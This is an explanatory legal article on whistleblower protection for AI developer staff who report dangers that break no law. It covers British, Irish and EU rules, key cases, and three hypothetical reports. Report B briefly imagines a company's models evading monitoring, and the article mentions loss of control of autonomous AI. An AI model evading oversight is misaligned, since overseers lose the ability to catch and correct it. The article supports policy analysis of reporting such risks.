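# Whistleblower protection for reports of danger where no law has been broken

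## How whistleblower laws decide which reports are protected

Whistleblower protection laws forbid employers to punish workers who report certain kinds of wrongdoing or danger. Typically, an employee discovers that the company is breaking the law and tells the authorities. If the company could dismiss that employee, few others would come forward. Most whistleblower laws protect only reports of a breach of law. Some also protect workers who report a danger to health or safety, even if no one has broken a law. Britain, Ireland and France have these broader laws. In the United States, such laws cover federal employees, employees of government contractors and private-sector workers in a few states.

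The difference matters to employees of companies developing advanced AI because much of what worries them is legal. An employee may believe, perhaps correctly, that a new model could help someone start an epidemic, but be unable to name any law the company has broken.

### The parts of a claim

A worker who sues over retaliation generally has to establish six things, and failing on one is usually enough to lose.

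The worker must belong to a class that the statute covers. Employees nearly always do, but some statutes define "employee" in a way that excludes independent contractors and volunteers. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide from the legal research institute LawAI, advises against this exclusion for AI because outside testers and auditors are well placed to learn of new risks.

The report must concern a protected subject, such as a crime or a danger to public health. This is often the hardest requirement for AI staff to meet.

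Whistleblower laws also usually require a *reasonable belief*, meaning one that was reasonable given what the worker knew, even if it proves wrong. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), a guide for a non-profit that supports AI insiders, frames the test as whether a reasonable person with similar expertise in equivalent circumstances would have believed the same. Under that test, a court would compare an engineer who interprets safety results with other engineers, not with the general public. A few statutes instead require good faith, which depends more on the worker's honesty than on the evidence.

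Protection often depends on the *recipient*, the person or body the worker told. California's general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code, covers reports to a government agency or inside the company, so it does not protect a worker who goes straight to a journalist. Other laws cover more kinds of recipient, sometimes under stricter conditions.

The employer must also have *retaliated*, meaning that it dismissed or otherwise harmed a worker because of a report. Ganz and Koch include punitive transfers, withheld promotions and threats. Shares and options make up a large part of pay at AI companies, so employers there can also harm workers through their equity. In 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, put nearly $2 million of vested equity at risk by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down after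 press coverage. The law had offered Kokotajlo little protection, as Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) recount in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*.

Finally, the worker has to connect the harm to the report. Employers seldom write down that they dismissed someone for speaking up, so the outcome often depends on who must prove what. Ganz and Koch recommend a two-step rule. The worker first shows, on the balance of probabilities, that the report contributed to the employer's action. The employer is then liable unless it shows, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway. Without such a rule, many claims fail for lack of proof. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. The company gave an unrelated reason, which she denies, and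 Sayidali and colleagues remark that almost no one can prove the dismissal was retaliation.

A worker who wins typically gets money or the old job back.

### Breach categories and danger categories

A *breach category* of protected reports covers actual or suspected violations of law. A *danger category* covers risks of harm, whether or not a law has been broken. One statute may contain both. The Federal Railroad Safety Act, for example, protects American railway workers who report violations of safety law and those who report hazardous conditions.

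Laws that cover reports of danger don't protect every such report. Without a broken rule to look for, the court considers how grave, likely and definite the danger is. Legislatures set different thresholds. American federal employees need reasonable grounds for believing there is a "substantial and specific danger", while California's AI statute protects reports of danger only if they concern catastrophic risk.

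The choice of category can determine whether a worker who reports a deadly danger is protected. Suppose a worker at an American food plant finds contamination that could kill dozens of people. Federal law forbids the sale of contaminated food, and the Food Safety Modernization Act protects plant workers who report violations, so this worker can point to a breach. Now suppose a tester at an AI developer has equally good evidence that a model about to go on sale would help an amateur kill as many people. If no law forbids the release, a whistleblower law that covers only reports of breaches would not protect the tester.

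The two industries differ in *regulatory density*, the number of specific legal duties that bind an industry and therefore the number of possible breaches its workers could report. Food law has developed over more than a century, while AI law is only a few years old and the people who best understand AI's hazards mostly work inside the companies. LawAI considers a case much like the tester's, in which a company knowingly deploys a model that gives bad actors effective help with bioweapons. It concludes that California's general statute would not protect an employee who told the government unless the company had also violated a law or regulation.

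The reasonable belief rule softens this somewhat. Where it applies to a breach category, a worker can be wrong about the law and keep protection, so the tester might argue that the release looked illegal. But that argument needs a rule that the release appeared to violate, and the tester may struggle to name one.

There is still a reasonable case for breach categories. With a written rule, employers know in advance which reports they must tolerate, whereas people can disagree almost endlessly about what is dangerous. LawAI adds that a law protecting every disclosure about advanced models would let companies obtain rivals' secrets by hiring their staff, and that publishing details of a dangerous capability might help others reproduce it. These last two risks seem to depend more on who receives a report than on its subject. LawAI suggests keeping the danger category and, if companies fear for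 their secrets, protecting only reports made to a secure government office.

American trade secret law makes it riskier to report a danger that breaks no law. Since 2016, the Defend Trade Secrets Act has given immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only if their sole purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. A worker whose warning about a lawful danger includes confidential test results cannot count on this immunity.

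### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of *frontier developers*, the companies that train the most capable AI models, published an open letter titled *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees. Five of them, all former employees, gave their names: Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler. The other six signed anonymously, and four of those still worked at OpenAI. The remaining two signers were Ramana Kumar, formerly of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and Neel Nanda, who still worked there. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

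The signers wrote that "ordinary whistleblower protections are insufficient because they focus on illegal activity", while the law did not yet regulate many of the risks that concerned them. Those risks ranged from entrenched inequality and misinformation to the loss of control of autonomous AI systems, which they thought could end in human extinction. They also complained that broad confidentiality agreements allowed them to raise concerns only with the companies that might be failing to address those concerns.

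What they asked for was not legislation. They called on AI companies to accept four principles:

- to drop agreements that forbid risk-related criticism, and not to punish such criticism by withholding vested pay;
- to set up an anonymous route for concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent expert body;
- to support open criticism, with trade secrets suitably protected;
- not to retaliate against people who publish risk-related confidential information after other routes have failed.

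The principles were at best a partial substitute for a statute, because a voluntary commitment binds only the companies that make it, and each company decides how far to honour it. The signers' complaint about the law was accurate for most of the United States, including California, but it was too broad. New York already protected private-sector workers who reported certain dangers, and so did Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters.

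### AI safety duties in late 2026

Regulatory density has risen since the letter, though unevenly.

The United States still has no federal statute aimed at developers of highly capable AI. In the Reuters article *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, Merken and Scarcella (2026) explain that a company that finds alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear duty to disclose it unless something else triggers one, such as a data breach or an effect on investors. An executive order of June 2026 created only a voluntary framework for giving the government early access to new models, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS. The government does have other powers it can use against AI companies, and the same month it used an export control directive to block non-citizens' access to two models developed by Anthropic.

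Three states have passed their own laws, but only California's is in force as of December 2026. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and Illinois's SB 315 takes effect in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. All three laws centre on published safety frameworks and incident reports. New York's law requires developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). The statute defines *catastrophic risk*, in part, as a risk of death or serious injury to more than fifty people or of more than $1 billion in property damage.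 Illinois also requires evaluation by outsiders. An early version of New York's bill included whistleblower protections, but legislators removed them, which CSIS calls a missed opportunity.

These laws create some violations that staff can report, such as concealing an incident. But they mostly require developers to describe their precautions and disclose their accidents. A developer that publishes a framework, follows it and then releases a dangerous model may not have broken any law.

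The EU goes further by requiring companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk" to test those models, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity, under *Article 55* of the EU AI Act. The definition of systemic risk includes foreseeable harm to public health and safety, with no minimum number of deaths. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The Act's rules on high-risk uses of AI will apply later, and Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) gives the new dates as December 2027 and August 2028.

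Britain has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, depends on companies' voluntary cooperation. The committee listed ten gaps, including the lack of compulsory incident reporting and insufficient protection for whistleblowers. General laws may apply to some AI systems, but the Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), called the legal landscape "patchy and confused". A dedicated AI law does not seem close. The government wants international agreement on safeguards first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

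### Three test reports

Three hypothetical reports by staff of AI developers show where statutes differ. In each, the company has broken no law and no commitment that it has published. The examples exclude broken commitments because breaking one can also be illegal. Merken and Scarcella point out that the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, can pursue a company that misrepresents the safety of its AI systems.

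- Report A: Tests before release show that a model gives untrained users working help with a dangerous pathogen. The company has dropped a safeguard that it had planned. Release is three weeks away.
- Report B: Current training methods will, within some years, produce AI systems that nobody can control.
- Report C: Company data suggest that a chatbot already in public use worsens delusions in a small share of its users.

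The assumption that no law has been broken is harder to believe in the EU than elsewhere. A developer that dropped the safeguard in Report A would have trouble showing that it had mitigated a systemic risk. Report C comes close to a practice that the AI Act bans outright, which the European Commission's *AI Act* page lists as harmful exploitation of vulnerabilities.

Report A should be the easiest for a danger category to cover, since it concerns one model, rests on test results and includes a date. Report B may describe the largest harm of the three, but it identifies no product or event, so the danger is hard to call specific. Experts also disagree about whether it is true, so an employer could dispute that the belief was reasonable. The harm in Report C may already be happening, but the evidence is statistical. The harm also reaches people one at a time, so a statute that protects only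 warnings of mass casualties could easily exclude it.

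## United Kingdom: danger to the health or safety of any individual

British whistleblowing law has had a category for danger to health or safety since 1999, when the *Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998* came into force. The Act added whistleblower protections to Britain's main employment statute, the *Employment Rights Act 1996*. These protections apply in England, Wales and Scotland. Northern Ireland has separate legislation, which has largely matched the British rules since October 2017, as Lewis, Bowers and colleagues (2020) explain in *Whistleblowing Law and Practice*, a supplement to their textbook.

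A worker's report is a *protected disclosure* if it satisfies section 43B, which covers its subject and the worker's belief, and one of sections 43C to 43H, which cover its recipient. The employer may not retaliate against the worker for making such a disclosure.

### The list of relevant failures

Under section 43B, workers must disclose information. They must reasonably believe that they are doing so in the public interest, and that the information tends to show at least one matter on a list. The statutory name for these matters is *relevant failures*:

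- (a) a criminal offence;
- (b) a person's failure to comply with a legal obligation;
- (c) a miscarriage of justice;
- (d) danger to the health or safety of any individual;
- (e) damage to the environment;
- (f) deliberate concealment of information about any of these.

Each item covers past, present and likely future events. In April 2026 Parliament's latest employment reforms added sexual harassment to the list.

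Lawyers call the lettered items limbs. Limb (b) is a very wide breach category, since it covers civil as well as criminal duties and the law of any country. Limb (d) is a danger category, and the term "relevant failure" fits it badly because a danger can qualify without anyone having failed at anything.

Limb (d) is broadly worded. It doesn't mention law, which has a separate limb. It doesn't require the danger to be "serious" or "substantial", so a risk of minor injury can count. The phrase "any individual" means that the danger need only threaten one person, who doesn't have to be a colleague. *Whistleblowing and whistleblowers*, staff guidance from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the British workplace safety regulator, includes risks to customers, patients, consumers and members of the public. The danger can also arise anywhere, so an employee in London can report that a product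 built in California endangers users in Brazil.

Under limb (f), a worker can also report a company for deliberately hiding test results that tend to show a danger, even if no law required the company to publish them.

The main limit of limb (d) is that it covers only health and safety. Loss of control of AI systems, the gravest concern in the Right to Warn letter, would plainly endanger people. Entrenched inequality, another of the letter's concerns, would be hard to bring under the limb, and misinformation would count only where it put someone's health or safety at risk. Lewis and colleagues note that a group of British parliamentarians suggested in 2019 that the law should also protect reports of "any harmful violation of integrity and ethics", including lawful ones. Parliament has not made this change.

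Section 43B doesn't protect workers who commit a crime by making the disclosure, for example by breaching the Official Secrets Act. It also generally doesn't protect lawyers who disclose something they learned while giving legal advice.

### Driving in snow: *Norbrook v Shaw*

In *Norbrook Laboratories (GB) Ltd v Shaw* (2014), the Employment Appeal Tribunal, which hears appeals from Britain's employment tribunals, confirmed that limb (d) does not require a breach of law. Norbrook, which sold veterinary medicines, hired Shaw in October 2010 to manage a team of sales staff who drove to customers all over the country. Heavy snow closed some main motorways that winter.

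On 30 November Shaw emailed the company's health and safety manager to ask what the team should do about driving in snow, and whether the company had a policy or a risk assessment. The company had neither, but the manager offered some suggestions. Shaw wrote back that the team were under a lot of pressure to stay on the roads and that "it is dangerous". A week later he emailed the human resources department, mainly about whether staff would get paid if snow kept them at home. He mentioned that he had driven through the snow himself and knew how dangerous it could be.

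Norbrook later dismissed Shaw. He had not worked there long enough to claim ordinary unfair dismissal, so he argued that the company had punished him for whistleblowing, a claim that requires no minimum service.

Norbrook argued that Shaw had only expressed an opinion about the weather, that the snow was obvious to everyone and that he had identified no wrongdoing. It also argued that the emails were too vague, because the company had sixteen sales territories and Shaw had not named the drivers at risk or the places where they were in danger.

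Mrs Justice Slade rejected all of this. She found that the emails, read together, gave the company information, namely that its drivers were in danger. It did not matter that conditions varied by day and place, since the whole team was exposed. On the lack of wrongdoing, she pointed out that danger to health and safety has its own provision. Such danger may often involve a breach of law, but the separate provision "shows that it is not restricted to breaches of a legal obligation".

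The decision has limits as a precedent. It settled only whether the emails could qualify, and Shaw still had to prove that they were the reason for his dismissal. The events also predate the public interest test. Shaw could have pointed to breaches if he had needed to, because workplace safety is heavily regulated. He cited the Health and Safety at Work Act and regulations that require employers to assess risks. The tribunal didn't need to decide whether Norbrook had broken any of these rules, and this part of the decision matters most to AI staff, who have far fewer rules to cite.

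*Norbrook* also suggests that the employer need not have caused the danger, since the danger in that case came from snow. By the same logic, an AI developer could not defeat a claim merely by arguing that any harm would come from criminals who misuse its model.

### Information, not just accusation

A worker has to give the recipient some facts. The leading case is the Court of Appeal's *Kilraine v London Borough of Wandsworth* (2018). Karen Kilraine, who managed education projects for the council, complained in one letter of "numerous incidents of inappropriate behaviour" towards her. In a later email she wrote that her line manager had failed to support her when she raised a child safeguarding issue.

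The court held that a disclosure needs enough factual content and specificity to be capable of tending to show one of the listed matters. Kilraine's letter was far too vague. In an example the judges took from an earlier case, a hospital employee who says that nobody has cleaned the wards for two weeks gives information, but one who says only that the hospital is breaking health and safety rules does not. The same accusation could qualify if the employee made it while pointing at used needles on the floor, because the context would supply the facts. Tribunals should not sort statements into "information" and "allegations", since many are both.

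Kilraine's email contained facts, but it failed because she relied on limb (b) and nothing in the email tended to show that the council had breached a legal duty. She had no particular duty in mind when she wrote it, and her lawyers could not identify one years later. Under limb (d), she would not have needed to identify a legal duty, but she would have needed to show why she thought a child was in danger.

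Under the 1998 Act, drawing someone's attention to information they already know counts as disclosing it. This helps AI staff, whose managers have often seen the same test results.

### Reasonable belief

The leading authority on mistaken but reasonable beliefs is the Court of Appeal's 2007 decision in *Babula v Waltham Forest College*. Babula had reported a lecturer's remarks that he believed were criminal. According to Personnel Today, the employment tribunal classed the remarks as incitement to religious hatred, which was not yet an offence, and struck out his claim. The tribunal relied on *Kraus v Penna Plc and Another*, a 2003 decision that a worker's reasonable belief in a legal obligation was not protected if the obligation did not exist.

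The Court of Appeal overturned that rule. The worker need only reasonably believe that the offence or obligation exists, as Barnett (2007) explains in *Whistleblowing Kraus v Penna*. Barnett describes the test as subjective, but it is only partly subjective. According to the Court of Appeal in *Kilraine*, the worker must actually hold the belief, and the belief must be reasonable.

*Babula* makes limb (b) more useful to AI staff because it would protect an employee who wrongly but reasonably thinks that British law forbids the release of a dangerous model. *Kilraine* limits this protection by requiring the employee to have had some legal duty in mind at the time. Under limb (d) the employee needs only a reasonable belief about the danger itself.

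### How likely the danger must be

If nobody is in danger yet, the worker must reasonably believe that the information tends to show that someone is "likely to be endangered". This requirement is the hardest part of limb (d) to apply to AI, because so many concerns about AI are about the future.

*Kraus* is the usual starting point. Kraus had warned that a client's plans might breach its legal obligations. The Employment Appeal Tribunal held that "likely" requires more than a possibility or a risk of a breach, according to the Law Gazette's *Public interest disclosures*. *Babula* overturned *Kraus* on reasonable belief, which is a separate point. But *Kraus* was about limb (b), and British courts have given the word "likely" different meanings in different statutes:

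- In *Bailey v Rolls-Royce (1971) Limited*, decided in 1984, the Court of Appeal considered a ban on making workers lift loads "likely to cause injury". It took the word to mean more probable than not.
- In a later disability case, the House of Lords decided that "likely" did not have to mean that. People can seldom tell whether a future event has a better than even chance, the judges reasoned, but they judge all the time whether a risk deserves precautions. The law firm Thompsons summarises the decision in *SCA Packaging Ltd v Boyle*.
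- Whistleblowers who ask a tribunal for emergency help must show that they are "likely" to win. There the word means something closer to certainty than to mere probability, as the Employment Appeal Tribunal accepted in *Ministry of Justice v Sarfraz* (2011).

The House of Lords' reading would help AI staff most. But even if "likely" means more probable than not, they have a good argument under limb (d). It requires that someone is likely to be *endangered*, and people can be in danger even if they will probably not be harmed. Shaw's drivers were in danger even though most of them could expect to get home safely. So a researcher who thinks there is a 5% chance that a model will cause an epidemic could argue that releasing it would almost certainly put people in danger.

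The employer's best reply is that nearly every product carries some risk, so this reading would make the word "likely" almost redundant. This objection has some merit. A tribunal would probably require more than a trivial risk, but the statute gives no figure, and neither *Kraus* nor *Norbrook* settles how small a chance of enormous harm is enough.

Once a product is on the market, a worker can argue that people are already in danger, and no longer has to show that danger is "likely".

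### The public interest test

Until 2013, workers could use limb (b) for purely personal disputes, because a tribunal had held that it covered breaches of their own employment contracts. Parliament responded by requiring workers to reasonably believe that their disclosure is in the public interest.

The leading case on the new words is *Chesterton Global v Nurmohamed*, a 2017 Court of Appeal decision on a complaint about managers' commission at an estate agency. According to the CIPD, the professional body for human resources staff, tribunals now consider how many people the wrongdoing affected, its nature and impact, and who the wrongdoer was.

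These factors should rarely be an obstacle for someone who reports a danger from a widely used AI model. They matter more when the danger is to one or two people at work. A complaint like Shaw's, which concerned a whole sales force, would probably still pass.

The test is what the worker reasonably believed, and tribunals still get this part of the law wrong. In *Bibescu v Clare Jenner Ltd* (2026), an employment tribunal decided that a worker's disclosures were neither in the public interest nor about a listed matter. The Employment Appeal Tribunal found errors of law in the tribunal's reasons and allowed her appeal on retaliation short of dismissal.

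### Whom the worker can tell

The conditions are stricter the further the recipient is from the employer. The table lists the conditions for each recipient in addition to those in section 43B.

| Recipient | Extra conditions |
|---|---|
| Employer (43C) | None |
| Another person responsible for the problem (43C) | Reasonable belief that it relates solely or mainly to that person's conduct or legal responsibility |
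| Legal adviser (43D) | The worker is seeking legal advice |
| Government minister (43E) | A minister appoints the employer or some of its members |
| Prescribed person, usually a regulator (43F) | Reasonable belief that the matter is within the regulator's remit and that the information is substantially true |
| Anyone else, such as the police, a member of Parliament or a journalist (43G) | Reasonable belief that the information is substantially true; no personal gain; disclosure is reasonable in all the circumstances; and one of three further conditions |
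| Anyone, for an exceptionally serious failure (43H) | As for 43G, but the failure must be exceptionally serious and the three further conditions do not apply |

Under section 43G, the worker meets the further condition if they have already told the employer or a prescribed person substantially the same thing, or if they reasonably believe that telling either of them would bring retaliation. Only where no prescribed person covers the matter can the worker instead rely on a reasonable belief that the employer would probably conceal or destroy evidence.

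Tribunals then decide whether the disclosure was reasonable. They look at who received it, how serious the matter was and whether it was continuing. They also consider any duty of confidentiality the employer owed to others, and what the employer or regulator did about an earlier report. A worker who ignored the employer's reporting procedure may have a weaker case.

Section 43H allows a worker to go straight to an outsider, including the press, and is the only one of these rules with a severity threshold. The failure must actually be exceptionally serious, whereas elsewhere the worker's reasonable belief is usually enough. If the tribunal finds the failure less serious than that, the worker loses the protection of this section, even if the mistake was sincere.

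The original Act also required workers to act in good faith when making disclosures to most recipients. Parliament removed that condition in 2013. Bad faith now affects only the worker's compensation, which a tribunal can reduce by up to 25%.

A little-noticed rule in section 43C could matter a good deal to AI staff. If an employer authorises a procedure for telling an outsider, a worker who follows it is in the same position as one who told the employer. If a developer gave its London staff the route to an independent expert body that the Right to Warn letter asked for, a report to that body would need to meet only the easiest conditions. Purely internal routes are less attractive. OpenAI's whistleblower channels run through its legal team, which would also defend the company, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*

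### Which regulator covers frontier AI

Because Britain has no frontier AI statute, an employee who wants to rely on section 43F must fit the danger into a prescribed person's remit, which the government wrote for another purpose.

HSE is the most plausible candidate. It is a prescribed person for health and safety, and safety law in Britain protects the public, as well as staff, from the activities of businesses. In its guidance, HSE predicts that most complaints it receives from individuals will be protected disclosures. A model that helps people make pathogens is very different from HSE's usual work on factories and building sites. But the employee needs only a reasonable belief that the matter falls within HSE's remit, so the disclosure might be protected.

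The AI Security Institute would understand such a report far better, but its expertise and its place in the government's science and technology department do not make it a prescribed person. Ministers must name a body in an order and describe the matters that workers can report to it. Before relying on section 43F, an employee should therefore check that the current order lists the Institute and that its description covers AI hazards. Without such an entry, the law treats a report to the Institute much like a report to a journalist, although a tribunal would surely be more willing to find it reasonable.

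Ministers can easily give a body prescribed status through a statutory instrument, a form of legislation that doesn't need a full Act of Parliament. They did this in 2026 for the Security Industry Authority, which regulates the private security industry, as it announced in *Greater protection for whistleblowing to the SIA now in place* (2026). Giving the AI Security Institute the same status would remove much of the uncertainty for staff in London, and would not require the government to regulate AI.

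### Who counts as a worker

The protections cover employees and many others, including agency staff, trainees and contractors who do the work personally. They don't cover volunteers or the genuinely self-employed. Most job applicants have no protection either, so a developer could refuse to hire someone who had reported a rival.

Protection for outside testers of AI models depends on their working arrangements. An employee of a testing company has protection against that company, and can report a danger to the developer as the party responsible for it. If an agency supplies the tester and the developer largely sets the terms of the work, the developer counts as an employer too. The law may not protect a freelance expert who tests models for several clients at all.

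The danger can be anywhere, but the worker normally has to work in Britain. People who work abroad must show a sufficiently strong connection with the country. Lewis and colleagues trace this test through several cases. A developer's employee in London could therefore be protected when a colleague in San Francisco who made the same report would not be.

### Remedies and gagging clauses

Workers can challenge retaliation in an employment tribunal. Examples in HSE's guidance include demotion, disciplinary action and withholding a pay rise. If the disclosure is the main reason for dismissing an employee, the dismissal is automatically unfair. There is no minimum period of service and no cap on compensation. Colleagues who took part in the retaliation can be personally liable.

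The "main reason" test is harder for whistleblowers to meet than the contributing-factor rule that Ganz and Koch recommend. In Kilraine's case, for example, the employer had lost much of its government funding, and the tribunal found that it had genuinely dismissed her for redundancy. Her disclosures therefore could not have made the dismissal automatically unfair.

An employer's sincere belief that a disclosure was not protected is no defence. Lewis and colleagues draw this from the case of *Beatt*. An AI company might be entirely convinced that its model was safe and that the employee was an alarmist, but it would still lose if the employee's belief was reasonable and the other conditions were met.

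A dismissed employee can also ask for *interim relief*, an order that keeps the employment contract in force until the full hearing. The employee must apply within seven days and have a very strong case. In *Sarfraz* the worker won an order but lost it on appeal, because he had not shown that the tribunal was likely to find his belief reasonable. A scientific dispute about the risks of an AI model could easily cause the same problem.

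Section 43J makes any agreement between a worker and an employer, including a settlement agreement, void to the extent that it would prevent a protected disclosure. A London employee who had signed a lifelong non-disparagement promise like OpenAI's could still report a danger to HSE or, under the right conditions, to a journalist. If the company then cancelled the employee's vested shares, the employee could argue that the cancellation was retaliation. But the promise is void only for protected disclosures, so an employee who reports to the wrong recipient loses protection from both retaliation and the contract.

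### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The only recent change to section 43B added sexual harassment to the list on 6 April 2026. Workers could already report harassment if it fitted another limb, and the government described the change as a clarification in its *Strengthening protections for whistleblowers factsheet*. Parliament could add AI hazards to the list in the same way. Limb (d) already covers most of them, so the change would mainly remove arguments about the word "likely".

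The Employment Rights Act 2025 will also let employees claim ordinary unfair dismissal after six months of service, and it will remove the cap on compensation, as the employment law firm Littler notes in *UK Employment Status Shake-Up Proposed*. An AI company employee dismissed after a year may then have a good claim without having to prove whistleblowing.

Wider reform is under discussion. *Understanding the effectiveness of the whistleblowing framework in Great Britain*, a review for the government published in July 2025, collected ideas for change. They included widening the definition of "worker", or protecting anyone who raises a concern in the public interest whatever their status, according to *Government publishes outcome of whistleblowing law review*, a summary by the law firm BDBF. The review's *Appendices A to K* also include a suggestion to create more prescribed persons for specific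 sectors, which would be the obvious route for AI.

On 12 October 2026 the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade opened a consultation, *Whistleblowing* (2026), on how the framework operates and how to reform it. The consultation, which closes on 8 January 2027, also covers a proposal to pay people who report economic crime to the Serious Fraud Office. These payments would not go to someone who reports a lawful danger. Two days later the department opened a separate consultation on employment status, *Make Work Pay* (2026), which could change who counts as a worker.

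### The three test reports in London

Suppose that an employee of an AI developer in London makes each of the three test reports.

Report A, about the model that helps untrained users with a pathogen, would very probably be protected if the employee made it to a manager. The test results supply the facts that *Kilraine* requires. The company has dropped its planned safeguard and release is three weeks away, so the employee can reasonably believe that people are likely to be endangered. The company could argue that the model adds little to what a determined amateur could find elsewhere, but even if that were true, the employee's belief would only need to have been reasonable.

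Protection is less certain for disclosures outside the company. HSE is a possible recipient. If no order names the AI Security Institute, the employee would have to satisfy section 43G before telling it, most simply by telling the company first and giving it a short time to respond. Three weeks is long enough for that. Going to a newspaper would be riskier, but the employee might meet the "exceptionally serious" test in section 43H by pointing to the approaching release and the number of lives at stake. If the employee published the dangerous instructions, it would be very hard to argue that the disclosure was reasonable.

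Report B is the weakest of the three. A bare statement that current training methods will produce uncontrollable AI looks like the opinion that Norbrook accused Shaw of offering. The employee could strengthen the report considerably by attaching evidence, such as experiments in which the company's models evaded monitoring, and by explaining why the problem should grow as models improve. The statute sets no time limit on future danger and does not require the worker to identify the victims. Disagreement among experts doesn't make a belief unreasonable, particularly when the employee is one of the experts. The requirement that the danger be "likely" remains a serious obstacle, because the danger depends on systems that do not exist yet. With good evidence, an internal report might well qualify, but it would be harder to persuade a tribunal that telling the press was reasonable.

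Report C, about the chatbot that worsens delusions, fits limb (d) well because delusions are a matter of health. If the data are right, the harm is already happening, so the employee does not have to show that harm is likely. The share of users affected is small, but danger to one individual is enough, and the total number affected would help with the public interest test. The data need only *tend* to show a danger, so the report can qualify even if the company fairly objects that people with delusions simply use the chatbot more. The employee should report the figures but leave out users' private conversations, because disclosing personal data without permission can be a crime and could therefore leave the employee with no protection.

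## Ireland and France: danger categories wider than EU law requires

*Directive (EU) 2019/1937*, usually known as the Whistleblower Directive, gave EU member states until 17 December 2021 to protect people who report breaches of EU law in certain areas, including product safety, public health, consumer protection and privacy. It does not require member states to protect people who report a danger that breaches no rule.

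The Directive defines "breach" more widely than usual, to include acts that "defeat the object or the purpose" of the listed rules. According to its recitals, such acts may not appear formally unlawful. An employee might therefore argue that a developer defeats the purpose of the EU AI Act if it completes every required assessment and then releases a model it knows to be dangerous. This comes close to protecting reports of dangers that break no law. But the employee must still identify a rule whose purpose the company is defeating, and a breach that has not yet happened must be "very likely".

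The Directive sets a minimum, and member states may protect other kinds of report, as Ireland and France do. Irish law covers danger to anyone's health or safety, and French law covers threats to the general interest.

### Ireland: the health or safety limb

Ireland's Protected Disclosures Act 2014 follows the British model closely. Workers must reasonably believe their information tends to show a *relevant wrongdoing*, the Irish counterpart of a relevant failure. The official consolidated text, the Law Reform Commission's *Protected Disclosures Act 2014* (2014), lists past, present and likely danger to "the health or safety of any individual" in paragraph (d) of the relevant wrongdoings. The danger can be in any country, and the worker's motive does not affect whether the report qualifies. Both private-company workers and public servants can rely on the list, according to a parliamentary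 answer in the Oireachtas (2019), Ireland's parliament.

The Irish Act is more generous than the British one in some respects. It has no public interest test, and courts must presume that a disclosure qualifies until someone proves otherwise. That presumption could decide a close case about a scientific risk.

Amendments passed in 2022 brought the Directive into Irish law, mostly from January 2023. They added a category for breaches and extended the concealment category to cover attempts to conceal. They also repealed a 2018 rule that protected workers who disclosed trade secrets only if they acted to protect the general public interest. The repeal helps AI staff, since a developer could call almost any unpublished test result a trade secret.

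### A butcher in pain: *Baranya v Rosderra*

The leading decision on paragraph (d) is a Supreme Court judgment by Hogan (2021), in *Tibor Baranya v Rosderra Irish Meats Group Ltd*. Baranya was a skilled butcher who scored many carcasses every day at Rosderra's meat plant. On 15 September 2015 he told his supervisor that he was in pain and wanted to change roles. He claimed he had also said the work was causing the pain, which Rosderra denied. The company dismissed him three days later, saying he had walked off the production line.

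Baranya had rejoined Rosderra only that July, after a short break, and employees generally need a year's continuous service to claim unfair dismissal. Whistleblowers are exempt from that requirement, so his claim depended on whether his complaint was a protected disclosure. The Labour Court, which hears employment appeals, decided that the complaint was a personal grievance and disclosed no wrongdoing by the company. The High Court agreed.

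The Supreme Court allowed his appeal. Hogan held that "any individual" includes the worker who is complaining. The Labour Court had relied on an official code of practice that wrongly excluded purely personal complaints about workplace safety.

Hogan wrote that the conduct need not breach any legal obligation, although it generally would. He described endangering someone through workplace practices as "wrongdoing" in an "extended (and slightly artificial) sense". This is the important passage for AI staff, and Phelan (2022) later quoted it at length in *Nolan v Fingal County Council*. The British tribunal reached the same conclusion in *Norbrook*, but Hogan's judgment comes from Ireland's highest court.

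Baranya still had to have given some information. Pain can have many causes, so just saying he was in pain would not have been enough, although the context might have implied that his work was to blame. Hogan adopted the British test from *Kilraine* and sent the case back to the Labour Court to establish what Baranya had said and whether it qualified.

The 2022 amendments narrowed the protection that the decision gave to personal complaints. Section 5(5A) now excludes interpersonal grievances that affect only the person reporting, and complaints to or about an employer that concern the worker exclusively. A complaint like Baranya's might fail today unless the work also endangered his colleagues. The amendments did not add a requirement that a law be broken, and a report about a dangerous AI model would rarely concern only one employee.

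### Safety researchers and the "function" exclusion

Section 5(5) of the Irish Act could deny protection to the people most likely to discover that a model is dangerous. It excludes any matter that the worker or the employer has the "function" of detecting, investigating or prosecuting, unless the matter involves an act or omission by the employer. A developer might argue that detecting dangerous model behaviour is the function of its safety researchers.

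*Nolan* is the main guide to what the exclusion means. Tom Nolan was responsible for Traveller housing at an Irish council. Some of the people he dealt with threatened him, and he was confronted at home. After he reported this to his manager, the council moved him to a lower-grade job. The Labour Court held that section 5(5) excluded his report because employers' general duty to keep staff safe would require them to investigate the threats.

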